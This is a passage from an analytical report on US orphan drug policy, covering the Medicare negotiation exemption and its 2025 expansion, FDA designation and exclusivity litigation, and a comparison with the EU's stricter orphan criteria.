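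Prices also rose faster after launch for orphan cancer uses, by an average of 94% from 2005 to 2023, compared with 50% for non-orphan uses. This comparison covers only 48 drugs, and weaker competition could explain the difference.

Yin's assumption that a narrow label does not raise a drug's price therefore looks nearly correct for subsets of common cancers. A company that splits a common cancer gains mostly from the tax credit and exclusivity, and little from a higher price.

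## Medicare negotiation and other laws that reuse orphan status

Since 2010, Congress has used orphan designation to decide which drugs are exempt from a hospital discount, an annual fee on drug makers and price negotiation with Medicare. Congress didn't change the FDA's test for designation, but a company now gains more by passing it, especially if many older Americans take its drug.

### Hospital discounts and the drug-maker fee

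The federal 340B programme requires drug companies to sell outpatient medicines at a discount to hospitals and clinics that treat many poor patients. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 opened the programme to more hospitals, including small rural ones and stand-alone cancer centres. But companies do not have to give these newly eligible hospitals the discount on a drug with an orphan designation.

In 2013, the health department tried to limit this exclusion to prescriptions for the rare disease. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued, and a federal court struck down the department's rule in 2014 and a second version in 2015. A rural hospital may therefore pay full price for a drug it uses for rheumatoid arthritis if the drug also has a designation for a rare disease, even if it isn't approved for that disease.

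The 2010 law also charges makers of brand-name drugs an annual fee, now $2.8 billion in total. The government divides it among them according to their sales to public programmes. Sales of an orphan drug do not count if its maker received the orphan tax credit for it. Because the total is fixed, this exemption increases what other companies pay. The exemption ends once the FDA approves the drug for a common disease, so a drug like Humira does not qualify.

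### The single-disease exemption of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of a limited number of drugs each year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, chooses among drugs that have no generic or biosimilar competitor and cost Medicare more than $200 million a year. It can select a biologic 11 years after the FDA first approved it, and most other drugs after seven. The negotiated price takes effect almost two years later, so companies can set their own prices for at least 13 years for biologics and nine for most other drugs.

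Congress exempted drugs for a single rare disease from Medicare price negotiation. A drug qualified if it had only one orphan designation and all its approved uses fell within that designation (Vogel, Zhao and colleagues, *Cost of Exempting Sole Orphan Drugs From Medicare Negotiation*, 2023). It could have several approvals for successive stages of treating myeloma, for example, but a designation or approval for a second disease would end the exemption. CMS ignored withdrawn designations, so a company could keep a drug exempt by withdrawing a designation it wasn't using.

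Vogel and colleagues estimated how much Medicare spending this exemption would have shielded from negotiation if the law had been in force from 2012 to 2021. They found 25 drugs, each for a single rare disease, that had passed the $200 million threshold in at least one year. Twelve of them would have been eligible for negotiation at some point in the decade. Medicare spent a median of $2.5 billion a year on these drugs while they would have been eligible. If negotiation had cut that spending by 22%, the average net reduction in the programme's first round, the exemption would have cost Medicare about $550 million a year in lost savings.

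Two of the 25 drugs show that the exemption is only loosely tied to need. Suboxone got orphan status because the FDA accepted that it would be unprofitable, yet it cost Medicare more than $200 million a year from 2015 to 2019. Tagrisso treats a biomarker subset of lung cancer, so a company could already get the exemption for a drug that treats part of a common disease.

Vogel and colleagues conclude that such drugs do not need the exemption. Eight of the older ones had earned a median of $8.1 billion worldwide before they could have faced a negotiated price, and the projected median for eight newer ones was $21.9 billion. Both figures are far above the usual estimates of the cost of developing a drug. But they cover only successful drugs, and a company deciding whether to start a project must also account for failures.

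### Whether it discouraged research into a second disease

Drug makers objected that the 2022 rule penalised a company for studying its drug in another rare disease. Pomalidomide (Pomalyst), a myeloma drug whose second approved use is Kaposi sarcoma, shows how this could happen. Each year, doctors diagnose myeloma in about 107 of every million Americans and Kaposi sarcoma in about two, so the second disease adds only about 2% to the number of new patients.

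Suppose that Medicare provides half of such a drug's revenue and that negotiation would cut Medicare's price by 22%. Adding the second disease would increase the drug's sales by about 2%, but the price cut would eventually reduce them by 11%. The company would therefore do better not to add the disease, even before counting the cost of a trial.

The FDA approved pomalidomide for Kaposi sarcoma in 2020, before the law existed, so the drug illustrates the incentive but is not an example of research the law prevented. Vogel and colleagues add that a company could still run a trial without seeking approval, or leave the trial to others, as with pomalidomide, where the National Cancer Institute ran it. But without approval, patients whose insurers refuse to pay for off-label use would benefit little.

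The objection also applied to drugs that might later treat a common disease. Under the 2022 rule, the 7- or 11-year clock started at a drug's first approval, even for a very small group of patients. A company could therefore lose valuable years in a large market by launching a drug for a rare disease first. Citeline's *IRA Gets More Orphan Friendly* suggests that this may have delayed or ended work on some orphan treatments.

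There is little direct evidence that companies responded in this way. In 2022, the biotechnology company Alnylam blamed the law for its decision not to start a late-stage trial in another rare disease. According to press coverage that Vogel and colleagues cite, experts disagreed about whether the drug would have sold enough to face negotiation.

Critics of the industry point to total investment instead. Patients for Affordable Drugs Now's *ORPHAN Cures Act True Cost to Taxpayers Balloons to Nearly $9 Billion* (2025) reports that spending on drug research reached record levels after 2022. But testing drugs for a second rare disease makes up a tiny part of that spending, so the total could rise even while companies avoided such research.

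Patterson, McKeefer and Finegold (2026), in *Early Patterns in Second Orphan Drug Designations*, found that 27 drugs gained a second active designation, 15 of them for rare cancers, in the six months after Congress removed the penalty in July 2025. The researchers work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, and they did not compare this number with any earlier period. Designation is also inexpensive and reversible, so a change in the number of trials or approvals would be better evidence of how companies responded, but it will take years to appear.

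Even if the penalty was serious, Congress could remove it by extending the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases or by ending it for drugs that treat only one. With either change, a company would lose nothing by adding a second rare disease. Vogel and colleagues preferred to end the exemption, which would save money, but Congress widened it.

### What Congress changed in 2025

The ORPHAN Cures Act became law on 4 July 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and budget law. It made two changes, which first apply to the prices that take effect in 2028.

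The exemption now covers a drug with any number of orphan designations, as long as the FDA has approved it only for rare diseases. If the FDA later approves the drug for a common disease, the exemption ends, but the waiting period before Medicare can negotiate its price starts at that approval. The drug's earlier years on the market no longer count toward the waiting period.

Vogel and colleagues' spending figures give a sense of which drugs this affects. Medicare spent $517 billion across their four categories from 2012 to 2021, a quarter of its total spending on prescription drugs.

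| Approved uses | Medicare spending, 2012–2021 | 2022 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare disease | $77 billion | Exempt | Exempt |
| Several rare diseases | $108 billion | Negotiable | Exempt |
| Rare disease first, common disease later | $75 billion | Clock starts at first approval | Clock starts at first approval for a common disease |
| Common disease first, rare disease later | $257 billion | Clock starts at first approval | No change |

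Drugs that began with a common disease account for half of this spending and gain nothing from the change, so a company cannot protect an established best-seller by adding a rare disease to its label. Companies that start with the rare disease can gain a good deal. Myshko's *Orphan Drug Loophole Shields Blockbuster Drugs From Price Negotiations* (2025) reports that Anna Kaltenboeck, a health economist, expects more of them to do so.

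#### Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex

Merck's Keytruda, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, was the world's best-selling drug in 2024, with sales of $29.5 billion. The FDA first approved it in September 2014 as an orphan drug for melanoma. In October 2015, the agency approved it for non-small cell lung cancer, a common disease.

Under the 2022 rule, Keytruda's 11 years ran from September 2014 to September 2025, so CMS could have selected it by the 1 February 2026 deadline, for a negotiated price starting in January 2028. Under the 2025 rule, the 11 years run from October 2015 to October 2026. That is too late for the 2026 deadline, so the earliest deadline by which CMS can select it is 1 February 2027, for a price starting in January 2029.

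The same calculation gives the dates for two related cancer drugs from Bristol Myers Squibb, using approval dates from KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025).

| Drug | First approval, for a rare disease | First approval for a common disease | Earliest negotiated price, 2022 rule | Earliest negotiated price, 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keytruda | September 2014 | October 2015 | 2028 | 2029 |
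| Opdivo | December 2014 | March 2015 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Yervoy | March 2011 | April 2018 | 2028 | 2032 |

Opdivo was approved only for rare diseases for about three months, but it gains a full year because CMS selects drugs once a year and Opdivo's new waiting period ended just after the 2026 deadline. Doctors administer all three of these drugs, and CMS could not select such drugs until 2026, so Yervoy gains four years instead of seven.

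Darzalex, Johnson & Johnson's antibody for myeloma, gains the most because it is approved only for rare diseases. CMS cannot select it for negotiation unless the FDA approves it for a common one. KFF counts Darzalex among the drugs that the 2022 rule left open to negotiation, whereas Vogel and colleagues had classed it as a drug for one disease, which would already have made it exempt. The difference probably comes from Darzalex Faspro, a version injected under the skin, which the FDA approved in 2021 for a second rare disease, light-chain amyloidosis.

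#### The effect on splitting

The new exemption also makes it more attractive to keep a drug's label narrow. In Yin's model, a company splits a common disease when the subsidy sF is larger than the off-label revenue it loses. If N is the present value of the revenue that negotiation would have taken away, the condition becomes

sF + N > (1 − λ)P(Q − 200,000).

For a drug that sells well to Medicare patients, N can easily exceed the tax credit. Suppose Medicare spends $1 billion a year on a drug and negotiation would cut that by 22%, or $220 million. The negotiated price would first take effect nine years after launch, so at a discount rate of 10% a year, avoiding it for the first year is worth about $93 million at launch, compared with $25 million for the tax credit on a $100 million trial.

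Before 2025, a company would have lost its drug's exemption from Medicare negotiation when it won approval for a second orphan subset of a common cancer. Now it can keep adding subsets, as long as it never wins approval for the wider disease. It still has to convince the FDA that the drug is unsuitable for the remaining patients, so the FDA's test matters more than it did when only the tax credit and exclusivity depended on it.

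### What the change costs

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, first put the cost of the 2025 change at $4.9 billion from 2025 to 2034. In October 2025, it raised the figure to $8.8 billion. Its first estimate had left out Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex. Soon after that estimate, outside experts told CBO that the change might affect more drugs, and Democratic lawmakers then asked for a revision, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*.

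CBO gave a range of $6.7 billion to $10.9 billion, depending on how CMS treats different versions of the three drugs. Medicare gives up more savings by excluding the drugs if CMS would have negotiated the infused and under-the-skin versions together.

In 2022, CBO expected negotiation to save Medicare $98.5 billion over ten years, and KFF points out that $8.8 billion is close to 10% of that. The true share may be higher, since CBO reported in 2026 that negotiation had saved less than first estimated.

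Other figures are for total Medicare spending on the affected drugs, which is much more than the change costs. KFF puts spending by Medicare and its patients at $17.5 billion in 2023, including $5.6 billion on Keytruda and $2.0 billion on Opdivo. These totals leave out drugs that doctors administered to patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare.

Two analyses in the journal *Health Affairs* in August 2025 looked at the same question, and Myshko summarises both. Kaltenboeck and Jennifer Chen projected which of 645 brand-name drugs would cost Medicare at least $200 million a year by 2030. Nearly a third of those would be exempt or face a delay. They found 43 drugs that could be exempt, 20 of them for cancer, and another 10 that could face a delay, on which Medicare spent $13.8 billion in 2023. The other analysis projected that Medicare would spend $6.09 billion on both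 versions of Darzalex in 2024.

Permanently exempting a drug from negotiation can cost Medicare as much each year as a one-year delay for a more popular drug. If negotiation cut Keytruda's price by 22%, the one-year delay would cost about $1.2 billion at 2023 spending. The same cut for Darzalex would save about $1.3 billion every year until biosimilars arrived. Both figures could be too low, because CMS obtained much larger cuts in its latest round of negotiations, as described below.

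Patients pay some of this money. KFF estimates that a 22% price cut would save a Keytruda patient in traditional Medicare about $3,300 a year in cost-sharing, before any help from supplemental insurance.

### Supporters, opponents and the position in late 2026

PhRMA defended the 2025 change by pointing out that more than 90% of rare diseases still have no approved treatment. The biotechnology trade association BIO called it a "pro-patient, pro-innovation proposal" in a statement to Axios (2025). CMS said the new protections preserve incentives for rare-disease research.

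These are good reasons to reward research into neglected diseases, but the exemption is a poor way to do it. Medicare doesn't negotiate the price of a drug that costs it less than $200 million a year, and most drugs for very rare diseases will stay below that. So the exemption can encourage a company to study such a disease only if its drug also sells well for another disease. BioCentury's *Pitched as savior for small biotechs, Orphan Cures Act boosts big pharmas* (2025) describes the protection of some blockbusters as an unanticipated effect of a law that supporters had promoted as help for small companies.

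In October 2025, Democratic senators Peter Welch, Ron Wyden and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a bill to reverse the change. *No Big Blockbuster Bailouts Act* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025) gives the example of the blood-cancer drug Imbruvica. Medicare had already negotiated a 40% lower price for it, which it could not have done if the 2025 rule had applied from the start.

The bill would let Medicare negotiate the price of any orphan drug on which it spends more than $400 million a year, however many diseases the drug treats. This is stricter than the 2022 law in one respect, because it would include drugs for a single rare disease. The median single-disease drug in Vogel and colleagues' study cost Medicare $567 million in its peak year, so more than half of the 25 would have passed the new threshold. The bill would also address most of the industry's objection, because adding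 a second rare disease would make a drug eligible for negotiation only if the extra sales pushed Medicare's annual spending on it over $400 million.

The 2025 rule remained in force in late 2026. In November, CMS published the prices that will apply from 2028. Its *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* lists 13 drugs, which do not include Keytruda, Opdivo or Darzalex. CMS had also selected Botox, but a court order has kept it out while its maker's lawsuit continues. CMS estimates that the new prices would have reduced Medicare's net spending on the 13 drugs by about 45% in 2025, or 33% counting the discounts that manufacturers already had to give.

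Also in November, CMS issued permanent regulations for prices from 2029 onwards. According to The Priority Review's *CMS finalizes Medicare drug price negotiation rule for prices effective in 2029* (2026), CMS will now treat a company's infused drug and its under-the-skin version as the same drug if the newer version contains hyaluronidase, an enzyme that helps the body absorb the drug. A company can no longer shield part of its sales by moving patients to the newer version. Gardner (2026) had reported in June, in *Medicare drug price rule may target under-the-skin Keytruda and Opdivo*, that the proposal could affect Keytruda and Opdivo. The rule does not help Medicare with Darzalex, since both versions of that drug are exempt.

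CMS will select up to 20 more drugs by 1 February 2027, in the first round that can include Keytruda and Opdivo. The senators' bill had not become law by late 2026, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

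## Limits on the FDA's power to refuse or withdraw orphan status

The FDA has to decide on orphan designation before it approves the drug for the disease, usually based on the company's own estimate of how many people have it. If the request meets the legal conditions, the agency must grant it, however profitable the drug looks, and it can rarely take the designation back. From 2014 to 2025, the FDA lost four court cases over the scope of orphan exclusivity. In 2017 and again in February 2026, Congress changed the law to match the FDA's position.

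### Checking the company's numbers

A company can request designation any time before it applies for approval to sell the drug for that disease. It must estimate how many Americans have the disease and list its sources. The FDA tells its reviewers to check the estimate against independent evidence.

GAO's 2018 audit examined how reviewers did this in 148 reviews of requests that the FDA received in the last three months of 2017. The orphan office was under pressure at the time because requests had risen from 185 in 2008 to 527 in 2017, and it had only recently cleared a backlog of 138 requests that had waited more than 120 days.

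Some figures in the table come from GAO's summary. The others come from the full audit, as reported in *Orphan Report* (Koblitz, 2018), *GAO Raises Questions on FDA's Orphan Drug Designation Process* (Brennan, 2018), and KFF Health News.

| GAO's finding | Reviews, out of 148 |
|---|---|
| Some required information was missing | At least 102 |
| The drug's regulatory history, such as adverse decisions by other agencies, was missing | Nearly 60% |
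| The drug's US marketing history was missing | 48 |
| The FDA granted designation although the initial review lacked information | 26 |
| The reviewer recorded no independent check of the patient estimate | 23 (about 15%) |

GAO's figures of 26 and 102 are hard to reconcile. If only 26 of the 102 requests with incomplete reviews succeeded, the FDA granted at most 72 of the 148 requests, or 49%, compared with 71% of all requests from 2008 to 2017. Many of the 148 companies may still have been answering the FDA's questions, or GAO may have counted only certain gaps to reach 26.

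An incomplete form doesn't mean the FDA made the wrong decision. The health department pointed out that many drugs have no regulatory history that early, and GAO's John Dicken said that experienced reviewers may already know a drug's history and see no need to write it down. But Center for Biosimilars describes a reviewer who recorded no earlier designations for a disease that had 36. The FDA also didn't tell reviewers how to use the background information it had them collect.

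The missing checks on patient numbers matter more, because the whole programme depends on those numbers. Abbey Meyers, who had persuaded the FDA to support the 200,000-patient limit, told KFF Health News that the lack of checks did not worry her. Many rare diseases have no population studies, so a reviewer may have nothing to check an estimate against. Meyers was disappointed that no government agency would pay for such studies.

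Most errors in these estimates would not have changed the FDA's decision. About 71% of the drugs with orphan status were for diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, so the true number would have had to be more than twice the company's estimate to disqualify the disease. If reviewers skipped the check equally often regardless of how many patients a disease had, only 4% to 5% of requests were both unchecked and for a disease with 100,000 or more patients. However, companies have the most to gain from a low estimate in those requests, and GAO did not test whether any of the 23 estimates were wrong.

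In February 2019, the FDA revised its review form and guidance and trained reviewers to use them. Reviewers now tick a box to confirm that they found no earlier designations, instead of leaving an ambiguous blank. The guidance explains when to tick the box and why earlier designations matter. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented. These changes should improve the FDA's records, but they don't give it a new source of patient numbers.

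The agency could learn little about a drug's eventual market from even a perfect patient count, which would not show what the company will charge, how many doctors will prescribe the drug off-label or which other diseases it will treat.

### What the FDA may consider

The FDA seldom refuses a request for orphan status outright. Of the 3,690 requests it received from 2008 to 2017, it had denied 5% by April 2018. Another 21% were pending the company's response to the FDA's concerns, and companies had withdrawn 2%. When the FDA did not grant a request, the most common reason was weak scientific evidence that the drug might work.

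Under the FDA's orphan drug regulations, the agency must grant a request unless it finds a reason for refusal in the rules. It can refuse if:

- the company has not shown that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, or that the drug would be unprofitable;
- there is too little evidence to make it medically plausible that the drug will work;
- the FDA has already approved the same drug for the same disease, and the company has no plausible argument that its version is better;
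- the request contains a false statement or leaves out important information.

A high price, large expected profits and existing approval for a common disease are not grounds for refusing or withdrawing orphan status. The FDA can inspect a company's accounts if the company claims that a drug for a common disease would be unprofitable, but it has no such power under the rules when the company relies on the patient count. The FDA therefore had no reason to consider how much Humira already earned when AbbVie requested designations for it.

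The FDA may ask a company how many people have the other diseases its drug treats, but it cannot refuse designation on the grounds that the combined total is over 200,000. Patients outside the designated group matter only in the test for an orphan subset.

In 2013, the FDA added a line allowing it to refuse any request that is "otherwise ineligible" under the regulations. The FDA's examples were a company that files too late and a product that isn't a drug. The line did not let the agency refuse a request because it thought a company did not need the money.

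#### When the number of patients grows

The FDA can revoke a designation only if the company made a false statement of material fact, left out material information that the rules required, or requested designation for a drug that did not qualify at the time. For an approved drug, revocation ends the exclusivity but not the approval, so the company can keep selling it.

The regulations expressly bar the FDA from revoking a designation because the disease has since grown past 200,000 patients. Multiple sclerosis and HIV/AIDS both passed that limit during the years Yin studied. A company that already had a designation for one of these diseases could keep it, but a rival that applied after the limit was passed with a similar drug would have had to find an orphan subset or show that its drug would be unprofitable.

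A good argument for this rule is that, without it, a company could lose its reward because its drug worked. The number of people living with a disease is roughly the number of new cases each year multiplied by the average number of years patients live with it. If doctors diagnose 20,000 people a year and patients survive for six years, about 120,000 people have the disease. A drug that doubled their survival would eventually raise the number to 240,000.

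The FDA recounts patients only when a company asks to change the wording of a designation. It rejects the change if it would put the number of patients over the limit on the day of the request.

The FDA can end exclusivity early if the company cannot supply enough of the drug, but not because it sells too much of it.

### Remdesivir in March 2020

Gilead Sciences' antiviral drug remdesivir shows how the timing of the count can produce an absurd result. Gilead requested orphan designation for remdesivir to treat COVID-19 in early March 2020, and the FDA agreed on 23 March. By then, the United States had 44,183 recorded cases, according to *Orphan Drug Designation For Remdesivir Is 'Consistent' With Precedent* (Sandburg, 2020). The total had to double slightly more than twice to pass 200,000, and it soon did.

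The regulations define prevalence as the number of people with a diagnosis when the company submits its request. The definition doesn't require the FDA to consider how fast a disease is spreading. By that definition, COVID-19 was a rare disease in early March, and a former FDA lawyer told Sandburg that the designation was consistent with earlier decisions.

For a drug that treats an infection, the FDA counts only existing diagnoses, but for one that prevents infection it looks at expected use. A vaccine qualifies for orphan status only if fewer than 200,000 people a year would receive it, so a COVID-19 vaccine for the general public would have been ineligible from the start.

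Gilead's orphan designation for remdesivir lasted two days. After public criticism, Gilead asked the FDA on 25 March to rescind it and waived all its benefits (Gilead, 2020). The FDA withdrew the designation the same day, and the European regulator said it would not grant orphan status to a COVID-19 treatment (Citeline, *Gilead's Request To Revoke Remdesivir Orphan Designation Reflects Pandemic Pressures*).

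If Gilead had refused to give up the designation, the FDA would have had no obvious way to revoke it. The agency could have done so only if the company had misled it or miscounted the cases in early March, and there is no sign that Gilead did either. Gilead could have claimed the tax credit on later trials and received seven years of exclusivity on approval, even though the drug treated a disease with millions of patients.

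Gilead said it could keep to its fast timetable without orphan status, which suggests that the reward did not lead it to develop the drug. Public pressure worked here because the public was closely following the search for a COVID-19 treatment. Few people would notice a similar request for a less famous disease.

### Exclusivity for new versions of old drugs

The FDA has more discretion over what orphan exclusivity protects than over which drugs get orphan designation, and it has used that discretion to limit exclusivity. Companies sued, and the courts repeatedly held that the FDA had exceeded the text of the Orphan Drug Act.

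| Case | The FDA's reading | Statutory words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Depomed* (2014) | A new version of an approved drug earns exclusivity only if it is clinically superior | "such drug for such disease or condition" | Exclusivity followed automatically when the FDA approved a designated drug |
| *Eagle* (2020) | The same as in *Depomed* | The same as in *Depomed* | The same as in *Depomed* |
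| *Catalyst* (2021) | Exclusivity protects only the approved use | "same drug for the same disease or condition" | Exclusivity covered the whole designated disease |
| *Neurelis* (2025) | The same as in *Catalyst* | The same as in *Catalyst* | The same as in *Catalyst* |

*Depomed* concerned Gralise, a new version of the nerve-pain drug gabapentin. To obtain orphan designation for a new version of an approved drug, a company needs only a plausible argument that it will be clinically superior, meaning that it is safer, more effective, or makes some other major contribution to patient care. The FDA required proof of superiority before it would grant exclusivity, and it decided that Depomed had not provided any.

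The FDA wanted to prevent companies from making a trivial change to a drug and starting another seven years of exclusivity. But the Act, as then written, barred the agency from approving a competing version for seven years after it approved a designated drug, and did not mention superiority. A federal district court in Washington held that the Act placed "a restriction on the FDA's ability to approve" competitors, and that the restriction took effect whether or not the FDA thought the company deserved exclusivity.

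*The Orphan Drug Act and Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, Inc., v. Becerra* (Rogers, 2023) explains that the FDA described the ruling as limited and announced that it would continue to apply its own rule. Congress wrote the superiority requirement into the Act in 2017. The appeals court in Washington still ruled against the FDA in *Eagle* in 2020, because the FDA had approved the drug in that case, a new version of a cancer drug called Bendeka, before the change.

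The 2017 amendment seems to have settled the question for newer drugs. According to Cooley's *Better Late Than Never*, companies have continued to challenge individual superiority decisions, but courts have upheld the requirement itself.

### How a narrow approval could block a whole disease

*Catalyst* was about amifampridine, the drug for Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome that Jacobus had once given away. The FDA approved Catalyst's version, Firdapse, for adults in November 2018. In May 2019, it approved Jacobus's version, Ruzurgi, for patients aged 6 to 16. Doctors could prescribe Ruzurgi to adults off-label, so its approval threatened Firdapse's main market.

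The Act prohibited the FDA from approving the "same drug for the same disease or condition". The FDA argued that this phrase was ambiguous and that the agency could reasonably read it as referring to the approved use. At the time, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A district court in Florida agreed with the FDA in 2020.

In September 2021, the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision. It found the statute unambiguous because Congress had written "disease or condition" when it could have written "use or indication". The court took the disease to be the one named in the designation, which was the same for both drugs. Firdapse's exclusivity therefore blocked approval of Ruzurgi for patients of any age, and the court set aside Ruzurgi's approval.

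Suppose a rare disease has 150,000 patients. A company obtains orphan designation for it but tests its drug only in the 15,000 patients who are easiest to study, and the FDA approves the drug for them. The FDA's reading would allow a rival to test the same drug in the other 135,000 patients and sell it for their use. The court's reading would require the FDA to refuse the rival approval for seven years, even if the original company never studied those patients. The company could meanwhile sell them its drug off-label without competition from another version.

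A company would then have less reason to run larger trials, because it would already have protection for the whole disease, and a trial in the remaining patients would cost money and might fail. Companies with a different drug could still compete, because orphan exclusivity applies only to the same drug.

The ruling did not extend exclusivity from one disease to another. The Eleventh Circuit distinguished *Sigma-Tau*, in which the generic was for a different disease from the one that still had exclusivity. By the same logic, if a company split a common disease, its designation would cover only the orphan subset, so even the court's broad reading would probably not block competitors in the rest of the disease.

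#### The second defeat

The FDA removed Ruzurgi's approval but announced in January 2023 that it would keep using its own reading of the law for other drugs. This led to another lawsuit, over two versions of the sedative diazepam for clusters of epileptic seizures.

Neurelis sells Valtoco, a nasal spray that the FDA approved in January 2020 for patients aged six and over. Aquestive makes Libervant, a film that dissolves inside the cheek. In August 2022, the FDA found that Libervant met its standards for patients aged 12 and over but could not give final approval because of Valtoco's exclusivity. Aquestive then applied for children aged two to five, whom Valtoco's label did not cover, and the FDA approved Libervant for them in April 2024.

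Neurelis sued, and in February 2025 a district court in Washington adopted the reasoning in *Catalyst*. Mayer Brown's *In Neurelis v. Brenner, The FDA’s “Indication-Specific” View of Orphan Exclusivity* (2025) reports that the court was not persuaded by the FDA's warning that a disease-wide reading would encourage companies to seek narrow approvals to block competitors more widely. By then, the Supreme Court had ended courts' general practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The district court cancelled Libervant's approval, and the FDA appealed.

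The FDA's warning makes sense, but its own reading also rewards narrow labels. Aquestive chose the two-to-five age group after Valtoco's exclusivity had blocked Libervant for older patients. Once Libervant was on the market, doctors could have prescribed it off-label to those patients too. Neurelis also complained that the FDA had accepted much less evidence from Aquestive for that age group than it had required of Neurelis. In the earlier case, Ruzurgi was approved for children, although Jacobus had run trials only in adults.

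Under the FDA's reading, a competitor can enter the market by winning approval for a small group of patients, which weakens the exclusivity Congress promised the first company. The courts' reading lets the first company use its own approval for a small group to keep competitors from serving everyone else with the disease. The second problem seems worse for patients, because it can leave no company with a reason to study most people with the disease.

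Mayer Brown points out that the FDA could instead have found Libervant clinically superior to Valtoco for young children, in which case the law would not have treated the two as the same drug. That finding would have required evidence of a real advantage, and it would not have resolved the dispute for other drugs.

### The February 2026 amendment

Lawmakers had introduced bills to reverse *Catalyst* since 2022 without much success. They then included the change in a large spending bill, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which became law on 3 February. Section 6605 changes exclusivity to cover the "same approved use or indication" instead of the whole disease.

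The FDA may now approve a competing version of an orphan drug for a different use within the same disease. In the invented example, a rival could seek approval for the 135,000 patients the first company had not studied, without having to prove that its version was superior.

The amendment applies to every orphan drug, regardless of when the FDA designated or approved it. Companies that had expected protection for a whole disease after *Catalyst* have therefore lost it. *FDA's Getting its Fix* (Koblitz, 2026) notes that the FDA will have to work out what each active exclusivity period still blocks, which could take some time.

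Section 6605 does not change who can obtain designation. A company can still request it for an orphan subset of a common disease, claim the tax credit on its trials, and get a separate designation for each rare disease. The FDA still cannot refuse on the grounds that the drug is already profitable. The Medicare exemption still depends on whether all of a drug's approved uses are for rare diseases, regardless of how far its exclusivity extends.

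Companies can also still obtain several exclusivity periods from one designation. Suppose the FDA approves a drug for 15,000 patients in 2027 and for the other 135,000 in 2030. The company's exclusivity ends in 2034 for the smaller group and in 2037 for the larger one. If the first approval had protected the whole disease for seven years, a competitor could have expected to enter in 2034. The amendment makes each period narrower, but it gives a firmer legal basis to the FDA's practice of granting a new period for each new use. Cooley expects that it could lead to more exclusivity awards within the same disease.

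Cooley also expects the FDA to ask for more specific labels, which would make it easier to see what each exclusivity period protects. A generic company could then more easily leave the protected patient group off its own label, which could help with the problem that FDA Law Blog identified for Velcade.

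## Europe's stricter conditions for orphan status

The European Union adopted an orphan drug law in 2000, with a patient limit close to the American one. A disease qualifies if it affects no more than five in 10,000 people, or about 225,000 of the EU's roughly 450 million. The American limit of 200,000 patients now equals a little under six in 10,000. The two systems differ mainly in what else a company has to show and when.

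### Need, benefit and a second check

To qualify in Europe, a disease must be life-threatening or chronically debilitating. If a satisfactory treatment is already on the market, the company must also show that its drug would bring "significant benefit", meaning a clinically relevant advantage or a major contribution to patient care. The FDA requires such a comparison only when it has already approved the same drug for the same disease. A company with a different drug can get American orphan status even if that drug is no better than existing treatments.

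A company can get orphan designation before it has proved significant benefit. *Use of biomarkers in the context of orphan medicines designation*, by staff and orphan committee members of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), explains that the committee accepts well-founded assumptions at that stage, such as pharmacology that suggests fewer side effects. When the company has trial results and applies for authorisation (the European term for approval), the committee checks all the conditions again. A drug that no longer meets them can still go on sale, but without orphan exclusivity.

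The FDA has no such second chance, even if a better treatment has appeared since it designated the drug.

Europe also offers a longer period of exclusivity. Each orphan use currently earns ten years, compared with seven in the United States, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EU Pharma Package* (2026). This exclusivity blocks similar drugs as well as copies of the same drug. But the EU has no tax credit for trials, so a company cannot collect most of the reward before the second check.

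### Subsets and biomarkers

Neither European regulators nor the FDA normally treat different stages or degrees of severity as distinct diseases. But for a drug to get orphan status for a subset of patients with a disease, the European guideline requires that it be ineffective in the other patients, while the FDA requires only that it be inappropriate for them.

A cancer drug that is too toxic for patients with early tumours might qualify for orphan status in the United States for late-stage patients only. In Europe it would generally not qualify, because it could still shrink an early tumour. The guideline specifically states that finding a group of patients for whom the likely benefits outweigh the risks is generally not enough.

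Europe is also stricter about diseases that overlap. The FDA treats pneumonia in people with cystic fibrosis as a separate disease. Under the European guideline, a combination of two conditions generally doesn't qualify unless the two together produce a new, measurable characteristic that the drug needs in order to work.

Europe sets two conditions for granting orphan status to a biomarker subset: the biomarker must have a plausible link to the disease, and the drug must have no effect in patients outside the subset. The EMA paper describes three applications that had difficulty meeting these conditions.

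| Year | Proposed group | The committee's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lung cancers with an ALK alteration | The drug also blocked a second protein, so it might help patients without the alteration |
| 2012 | The quarter of breast cancers with the protein P-gp that the company expected to resist several drugs | Nearly all breast cancers may contain P-gp, and the 25% cut-off was arbitrary |
| 2013 | Lung cancer in patients with the immune marker HLA-A2 | The marker describes the patient's immune system, not the cancer |

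The paper's description of the unnamed drug in the 2011 case fits crizotinib, one of the 13 biomarker drugs with American orphan status that Kesselheim and colleagues studied.

The committee went furthest beyond the American test in the 2013 case. It was willing to accept that the drug would not work in patients without HLA-A2, so Yin would not have called this artificial splitting. The committee still objected, because a company could divide almost any disease by its patients' immune or genetic traits.

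In Europe, a company has to defend its biomarker again at authorisation, so it cannot rely on early laboratory evidence alone. The outcome is harder to predict because a wider laboratory screen may find that the drug acts on a second target. For example, some later studies suggested that cetuximab, a cancer drug once thought to work only in bowel tumours with a normal KRAS gene, also helped certain patients with KRAS mutations.

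### What happened to 814 American orphan approvals

*Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, *PLOS Medicine*, 2026) covers 814 orphan approvals that the FDA granted from 2011 to 2023. It reports whether Europe had authorised each drug for the same use by the end of 2023. The table gives the results, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

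| Status in Europe | All approvals | Cancer | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised with orphan status | 235 (29%) | 89 (25%) | 146 (32%) |
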